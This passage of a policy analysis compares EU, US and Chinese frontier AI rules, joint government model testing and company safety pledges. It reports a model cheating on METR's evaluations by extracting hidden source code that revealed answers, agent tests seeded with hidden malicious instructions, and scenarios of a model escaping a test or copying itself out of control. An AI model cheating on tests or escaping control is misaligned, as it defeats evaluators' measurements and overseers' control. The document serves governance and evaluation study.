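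A company can deal with most differences between the EU's rules and those of the American states by following the stricter rule. Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, without putting anyone's life in immediate danger. The EU's code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, California allows 15 and New York will allow three. A developer that reports to all three offices within three days meets every deadline. Similarly, a developer that writes a safety plan for every model above 10^25 calculations has also covered those above 10^26.

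China's political rules, such as a ban on chatbots criticising the Communist Party, have a different purpose from safety rules, and stricter testing will not reconcile them with foreign law. The American government has political aims too, and a model's answer about Taiwan is unlikely to satisfy both governments. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and his administration told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

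A company can often avoid this conflict by running different versions in different countries, just as platforms show different posts in different countries. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China. It is harder to keep versions separate for open-weight models, because anyone in any country can download and run the same parameters. Chinese developers publish many such models. Users abroad can retrain one to change how it handles political topics, but they can also remove its safeguards this way.

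The two governments also disagree about what counts as a safety problem. TC260's framework lists other countries' export controls on chips and software as a risk to the AI supply chain. China has proposed export controls of its own. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft with 40 additions to its list of restricted technologies, many of them in AI, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft would ban exports under 14 of the additions and require a licence under the other 26. The ministry required exporters to register in the meantime.

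But some rules about content do not divide the great powers. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the EU began to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover. American federal law also makes it a crime to publish such images, and China bans all pornography. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts also largely agree on severe risks, but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

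These rules therefore don't yet form rival standards in Drezner's sense. The European and American state rules on safety procedure are close enough for one company to follow both. Each government sets rules on political content for its own market, as it does for online posts. China could still turn its agent standard into a rival by pressing other countries to adopt it. China is also wary of rules that others write. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that when American AI companies proposed to slow development together, the state newspaper China Daily answered that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

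### Whether one set of rules is spreading

The European Commission hopes that other countries will follow its lead, and its *AI Act* page describes the law as positioning Europe "to play a leading role globally". Safety testing looks like a good candidate for the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad, because training a second model for Europe would be very expensive and the test results are valid for the same model anywhere.

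Company documents give some support to this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, covers the four risks in the EU's code: cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its main safety policy in April 2025, and California's law doesn't require it, so the EU is the most likely reason for its return.

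The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because companies also influenced the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before either law existed, and the experts who drafted the code borrowed much of its structure from documents like these. Companies that appear to have adjusted to the rules may therefore only be describing what they already did. OpenAI's document also shows what the company has promised regulators, but it doesn't show whether European law led the company to delay a release or add a safeguard.

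Companies can also withhold products from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models, complaining of unpredictable regulation. This is expensive if the European market is large, but it means a strict rule may delay products in Europe without changing them elsewhere. A better test of the Brussels effect would be whether companies apply the code's procedure to models they never offer in Europe.

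California's influence is easier to document, and it has spread more through other legislatures than through company practice. New York modelled its law on SB 53. A 2026 Utah bill, HB 286, used SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 calculations and $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The leading bill in Congress uses at least the same computing threshold. If it passes, a state rule will have become national, as California's car standards often did.

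The companies have not brought any of this to China. American frontier developers have no chatbots there that would have to meet Chinese rules, and the CAC's recent penalties concern other matters. Mills reports that the agency punished the video-editing app Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly.

### A great power with several positions

In Drezner's theory, each great power has one preference, but the United States has at least three on frontier AI. The White House wants few rules, all of them federal, several states have passed or proposed their own, and Congress is about to change hands.

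In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law. Only Congress can do that directly, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

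The White House can still stop a state bill through political pressure. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia, and the bill died there. Fiefia then unseated a state senator and plans to try again (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The industry has a reasonable argument for a single federal law. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, warns that states may define AI products differently and that small companies would bear the heaviest costs. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he assumes would follow. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure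 rests on the group's own assumptions.

Congress might settle the matter with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The original bill would stop states from adding duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, the original clause would stop New York from requiring reports within 72 hours. Trahan's version would allow New York's deadline but override a state deadline of 30 days.

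The November 2026 elections made Trahan's version more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a strict law would still need Republican support or Trump's signature.

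The theory's prediction depends on who speaks for the United States. On a scale of how strict each wants frontier rules to be, the White House is at 1, California at 6 and the EU at 9. The numbers are invented, but their order reflects the actual positions. If each would move up to 3 points to get a common rule, the EU would accept anything from 6 to 12. The White House would accept nothing above 4, so the two have no bargaining core (no rule both would accept). California would accept anything from 3 to 9, so it and the EU could agree on any rule from 6 to 9.

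Only the federal government can sign a treaty, so a formal international standard depends on the White House and the Senate. But AI companies must also obey state law, so a common practice can develop on both sides of the Atlantic even while the federal government opposes it. European officials seem to think the American position could change. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the elections, hoping that a weakened Trump would make agreement easier.

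This choice brings back the risk of circular reasoning. A researcher could decide that California was the real great power if the EU and the United States converge, or that the White House was if they don't. The forecast therefore has to name in advance which body's preference counts, and for a binding international rule that should be the federal government.

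## Joint model testing by government institutes

Frontier AI rules in Europe and California rely heavily on developers' tests of their own models, but two careful testers can get very different results from the same model. A government can't rely on someone else's test unless it knows how the tester ran it. Since 2024, a network of government institutes has tested models jointly to find out where its members' methods differ and agree on better ones.

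### Two measurements from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for OpenAI's flagship model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. These features also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

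These memory features mattered more than how long the model reasoned. Astra scored 96.7 percent on the harness with OpenAI's features and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other measures what a model can do with its maker's own features. People can easily confuse the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a misleading comparison that was widely shared and that TNW itself had published. It set Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness.

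METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had a different problem when it tried to measure Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

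METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

For example, suppose a model solves five of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails two. It scores 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 71 percent if the tester discards the three tasks it cheated on. If a law required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would need them under two of METR's three scoring methods. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term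 trend.

### What a test standard would have to fix

An evaluation standard would have to specify the tasks, the tools, the effort spent drawing out a model's abilities, the scoring and the reporting. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from the network of institutes, gives advice on all of these for simple automated tests.

The tasks must be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones and new to the model, because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk. A standard must also specify which tools the model gets, such as web search, code execution or memory, and how much text it may produce.

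Elicitation, the testers' term for drawing out a model's ability, can understate that ability if the prompt is poor and exaggerate it if testers have refined the prompt on the final questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the tasks into separate groups, with two to five tasks for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 percent for refining the prompts and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. With 100 tasks, that could mean 4, 72 and 24. But a score of 50 percent on 24 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so a reliable result needs a much larger set.

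Scoring rules have to cover cheating, repeated attempts and who does the marking. A model that succeeds on 20 percent of its attempts at a task will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time. The higher figure matters more if a criminal can keep trying. Testers often use another AI model as the judge because it is cheap, and NAAIMES advises them to check a sample of its marks against human ones.

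A test report should give the model version, the settings, the uncertainty and whether the safeguards were on. It should also mention any sign that the model recognised that it was being tested, since the model may behave differently in real use. Readers also need to know who could change the report. METR disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, although METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions.

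NAAIMES leaves agent tests for later guidance, and both 2026 measurements were agent tests. Many of its recommendations apply to agents anyway, including one to search the records for cheating. But it sets no rule for counting the cheating found, so a tester could follow the advice carefully and still report any of METR's three figures.

### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

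In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, which the government hopes will build trust in AI and help people adopt it. Britain became the coordinator. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

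The narrower aim is easier to agree on because governments can share a method for measuring how well a model hacks without deciding how much hacking ability is too much. This aim probably also helped keep the United States in the network, since the White House wants few rules on AI.

In February 2026 the network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled. The full guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul, 20 months after the network was founded. That was hardly faster than an ISO standard. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

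### Three joint tests

The network had published three joint tests by October 2026.

| | November 2024 | June 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two models acting as agents on fraud and data leaks; two open models on hacking |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a knowledge test in 14 languages | Requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards, in ten languages | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking challenges |
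| Who ran the main tests | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and leaks; United Kingdom, EU and Australia for hacking |

In the first test, three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Singapore measured a score of 89.9 percent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams compared their code and found differences in how it picked out the model's final answer and how much text it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

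The reading comprehension scores differed for another reason. The United States gave the model detailed instructions, asked it to reason step by step, and got a score of 82.7. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. Nobody had made a mistake, so the institutes could have closed the gap only by agreeing on how much help to give the model.

For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and an AI judge and human annotators decided whether each response was acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1 percent of one model's responses and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against attempts to bypass them, but protected intellectual property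 well.

The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses and 15 percent of those in Telugu, an Indian language. Often a model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning.

Some disagreements came from national law. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by the legal and cultural standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests meant to be malicious no longer made sense as tests under those standards. A common method can't remove these disagreements unless the members also agree on whose law applies.

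The third test gave agents tools, such as simulated email and bank accounts. Some tasks openly asked for help with a crime. Others were harmless but had malicious instructions hidden in a file, or left out details that a careful agent would ask about. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 and 23 percent. These rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed some of the harmless tasks if it could not use the tools.

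The two AI judges were less reliable here, disagreeing with humans on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The humans also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

In the hacking challenges, the testers changed one setting at a time. Adding instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect, and the choice of challenges mattered far more. One model ran out of its text allowance on about 81 percent of its failed attempts at the harder set, but doubling the allowance hardly helped. These findings seem to conflict with Astra's results, where the harness made a huge difference, but the models here were weaker and the testers did not vary how the models remembered earlier reasoning. A standard that fixed only the settings that mattered in 2025 would have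 omitted the most important setting for Astra.

Influence within the network is uneven. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and provided the scoring method. Canada ran no models either, so national income can't fully explain which institutes did. Adan and colleagues caution that the records don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

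Singapore and Britain helped lead all three tests, although neither is a great power in Drezner's theory. The United States helped lead the first, but the reports on the other two do not list it as a participant. Smaller states could lead partly because no country had to change its laws for the tests.

### Whether this is a club standard

The network has limited membership, like the bodies that produce club standards, but its guidance is voluntary advice for independent evaluators. Companies and countries that ignore it do not lose access to a market. Outsiders also have little reason to resist it, because keeping records and dividing up test tasks are small burdens compared with delaying a model. The guidance is closer to a modest harmonised standard that China has not helped to write than to a club standard.

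The network's testing methods could gain force through European law. The EU's Code of Practice already requires that others be able to reproduce a developer's evaluations, and the Commission's AI Office belongs to the network. If the office began to judge developers' tests by the network's methods, foreign companies would have to use those methods to sell their models in Europe. The pressure would then come from the EU's market rather than the network, as in the Brussels effect.

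### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Adan's co-author Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a much more coercive arrangement. Governments would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. It would check whether each country's regulator enforced them, and then certify the country instead of individual companies. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and would stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries. The plan borrows from the Financial Action Task Force and international audits of aviation safety.

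Haydn Belfield proposes a similar certificate in a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI. An international agency would certify national rules, and only countries with a certificate could import advanced chips. Separately, the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together in a public-private project, which Belfield argues could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single country or by large technology companies.

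Both plans need a chokepoint, and advanced chips are the best candidate. American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Suppose a country would be 5 units worse off if it regulated AI properly and 8 units worse off if it lost imported chips, so it would regulate. If export controls had already cut it off from most of these chips, losing the rest might leave it only 2 units worse off, and it would refuse.

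China is in roughly that position. The United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022, and China is building its own chip industry. The club could offer to lift the controls in return for certification, but the United States imposed them largely for military reasons, which a certificate for civilian AI would not remove.

Trager's import ban would be harder to enforce than the chip controls. A customs officer can identify a chip but can't tell whether an engineer used a foreign model to design a car part. Open-weight models make enforcement even harder, because a firm can use one without buying anything from the country where it was developed.

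As with money-laundering rules, laws would be easier to check than practice. The power supply of a very large data centre is hard to hide, but certifiers would also have to judge whether a national regulator's tests were any good. Current methods are so loose that a government that wanted to keep its certificate could score Sol at 11.3 hours, while a rival that wanted to exclude that government could cite 270 hours. The institutes' slow technical work therefore has to come before any fair system of penalties.

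Belfield's partnership would partly avoid this problem, because the allies would work on the same models and could watch each other, though they would still know little about models trained elsewhere. Concentrating both the chips and the most capable models in one alliance would also give China a strong reason to build a rival system. Neither plan could work without the American government, which currently opposes much milder domestic rules.

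### Whether to admit China

The China AI Safety and Development Association could be China's member. Chinese research institutions formed it in February 2025 as a counterpart to the other countries' institutes. The argument for inviting it is that an agreed testing method would make each country's results harder for the other to dismiss. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, on its own. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises its conclusion. Chinese developers have little reason to trust a rival government's score, and Americans would have the same doubts about a Chinese one.

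Agreeing on tests is also cheaper before each side has built its laws and laboratories around different ones. China already has numerical rules for testing chatbots. If it also develops its own methods for testing agents, merging the two sides' methods later could be as expensive as replacing a phone network early in its life.

The main argument against joint testing is the need for secrecy. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain expert knowledge about the hardest steps, along with the correct answers. The prompts that draw out a dangerous ability also work for someone who wants to use it. A rival could also learn from the results which models are worth stealing.

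This problem already limits cooperation among the current members. UK AISI describes a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their methods openly but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons and ways around a model's safeguards. The three joint tests did not cover chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and relied largely on public test questions, so most of their content would have been safe to share with China.

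Institutes could share a testing method but keep their questions secret. For example, China and the United States could each write 200 secret questions about pathogens, follow the same rules for prompting and scoring, and publish only the scores. But neither could then check whether the other's questions were hard enough. A host could solve this by running one side's models on the other side's questions without showing either side the other's material. NIST is building a similar system for ordinary scientific tasks, with data that providers keep hidden from everyone else. China would be unlikely to send its secret questions to an American agency, though, so the two countries would need a host they both trusted.

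The United States might also leave the network if China joined, in which case the network would have swapped one great power for another. Inviting China to work on general methods, such as how to count cheating or check an AI judge, would be much less risky than full membership. The network could do this work with public questions and open models, as it did in its first test.

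## Safety pledges by companies and summits

The government institutes that test models together can't force developers to act on the results. Outside the EU and a few American states, whether a company holds back a dangerous model depends mostly on its own promises. Companies have made many such promises since 2023, and governments have signed declarations. The test for sham standards used for online content also applies to both. A text works if it sets a measurable duty, someone checks compliance, breaches have consequences, and conduct changes.

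### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Magic, NVIDIA and two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the pledge. Under it, each company's framework must set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe what the company will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at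 all. The company must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

The companies choose their own thresholds, although the text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. They may keep commercially sensitive information private. They may change their approach if they publish their reasons.

### Who published a framework

METR's early list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has 11 frameworks, including a draft from xAI. NVIDIA later published a twelfth. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, names six signatories that had still published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight without a framework.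 The other two are presumably IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Nor had Mistral, although it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give one to the European Commission.

Twelve of the 20 signatories therefore kept the central promise. But three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks, and the commitments drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. The pledge probably did change what companies publish. Nine of the other 17 signatories kept the promise, and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, over half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, the year of the deadline.

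### How far the frameworks meet the text

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul text, which asks for much less than a nuclear regulator would. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

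Some of the criteria overlap with the Seoul duties. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 percent for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But every company scored below 25 percent for defining the risk it will accept, because most use words such as "severe" without saying what would count. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold, although the Seoul text was meant to make that possible.

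Some thresholds have become vaguer. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave the example of AI research running at twice its 2020–2024 pace. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". An outsider could tell that research running at 2.2 times its 2020–2024 pace had passed the old example, but not whether it had met the new threshold.

xAI also weakened its framework in August 2025. It removed the specific thresholds in its draft and a commitment to have outside testers try to defeat its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. If neither company explained them elsewhere, this looks like a breach of the Seoul text, which allows changes only with public reasons.

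Google DeepMind's newer version also lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts up to 10 percent more risk than the other's latest model. After eight releases, the risk could more than double.

A good framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but by April 2024 three of them had reportedly not given Britain's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of older voluntary commitments that found companies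 did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content, which outsiders can check, and worst on protecting their models from theft, which depends on server security that outsiders can't inspect.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 went further than most safety pledges. It committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

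The company's argument has some merit. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. If one company promises to pause whatever happens, its rival does better by continuing, because it gets 4 instead of 3, and the company that promised gets 0.

A promise to pause only if the rival does would work better. The rival would then get 3 by pausing and 1 by continuing, so it would pause. But each company would need to be able to check that the other had stopped, since a rival that secretly continued would still get 4. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. Companies would then not have to rely on each other's word, but the great powers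 would first have to agree to the treaty.

Anthropic did not abandon the rest of its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. Anthropic now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of non-binding safety goals. It also promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

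Many outsiders nonetheless think Anthropic broke its word, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, so the reason Anthropic gave fits poorly with its promise there. Anthropic did explain the change at length, as that text requires.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already paid for. It dropped the pledge that could have hurt its business far more, since a pause might have let competitors overtake it. One company's decision can't show that every pledge would fail in the same way, but Anthropic had built much of its reputation on safety. If it would not keep a commercially risky promise that its rivals had not matched, less cautious companies are unlikely to do so.

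### Declarations by governments

Governments have signed a declaration at each of the four AI summits since 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They agreed to identify shared risks from frontier AI, study them together and develop policies suited to their own circumstances, but the declaration set no limit on any model.

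Governments issued two texts at the Seoul summit. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, which called for safety, innovation and inclusivity. Twenty-seven countries and the EU, but not China, signed a more specific ministers' statement. Its signatories aimed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

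The Paris declaration of February 2025 dealt mainly with wider access to AI, openness and sustainability, and contained no such thresholds. About 60 countries and organisations signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

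At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration promoted voluntary, non-binding initiatives and emphasised spreading the benefits of AI.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the texts moved away from limits on dangerous models. This fits Drezner's account of sham standards. The refusals by the United States and Britain to sign in Paris fit it less well, because signing would have committed them to almost nothing in practice. Governments apparently also care about what signing signals, and Britain's complaint was partly that the text was too weak.

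### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
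- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not specify a single testing method. It also sets no thresholds and includes no promise to withhold a model, the commitment that would cost companies most, so it is weaker on this point than the Seoul text. In June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a move away from that approach and towards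 what Trump called "self-policing".

The accord could still change how companies are run. In SaferAI's study, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI all scored 10 percent or less for having a board committee that oversees risk. OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA scored zero on internal audits. The scores are based on published frameworks, so they may miss arrangements a company doesn't describe, but they provide a baseline for judging the accord later.

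Little of that change is visible so far. On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to hold the first board review by that date too. Anyone will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be much harder to find out what the auditor was allowed to see, because the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

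### The test applied

| Text | Measurable duty | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Yes for publishing a framework on time; weak for thresholds | Outside researchers, who can read the frameworks but not inspect practice | Criticism, unless a later law applies | Nine companies published a first framework |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023–2026 | Partly, since Anthropic defined the trigger | Mainly Anthropic | Criticism | Uncertain; Anthropic dropped the pledge but kept its existing safeguards |
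| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | Nobody | None | It started regular summits and joint scientific work |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | A target date for shared thresholds | Nobody | None | No shared thresholds by the Paris summit |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | None | Nobody | None | None evident |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | None | Nobody | None | None evident |
| White House accord, 2026 | Yes for hiring an auditor; weak for the quality of controls | An auditor that each company chooses | None in the accord | Too early to judge |

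The Paris and New Delhi declarations are clear shams by this test. The Seoul company commitments are harder to classify because they made companies publish something but let them decide how strict it would be.

### What the pledges made possible

Defenders reply that the pledges gave lawmakers something to build on. Companies were already publishing safety frameworks when the EU's code and California's law began to require them. As with the ozone treaties, a weak text came before binding rules. But the EU's code sets its own criteria for what a framework must contain, so the pledges probably contributed the idea of a framework more than the wording of the rules.

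Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Such comparisons make it harder for a company to claim that a stricter rule is impossible when a competitor has already adopted it. But the results depend on the criteria. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

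Turning pledges into law can also make companies promise less. California may fine a company for breaking its own framework if it writes that it "will" pause at a threshold and then doesn't, but a pledge that it "may consider" pausing would be hard to break. In December 2025, just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues consider less comprehensive than its main policy. This doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to limit its liability, and xAI had weakened its wording months earlier. But regulators who rely on companies' own promises will probably need to set minimum requirements for them.

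### No shared plan for emergencies

Even if every company kept its promises, each safety policy would cover only what that company does on its own. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on preventing a disaster and say little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. One of its examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

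Suppose the developer plans to ask cloud companies to shut down any server running the escaped model. The cloud companies plan to wait for a government order, and the government expects the developer to tell it which servers to target. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but the model keeps running while they wait for each other.

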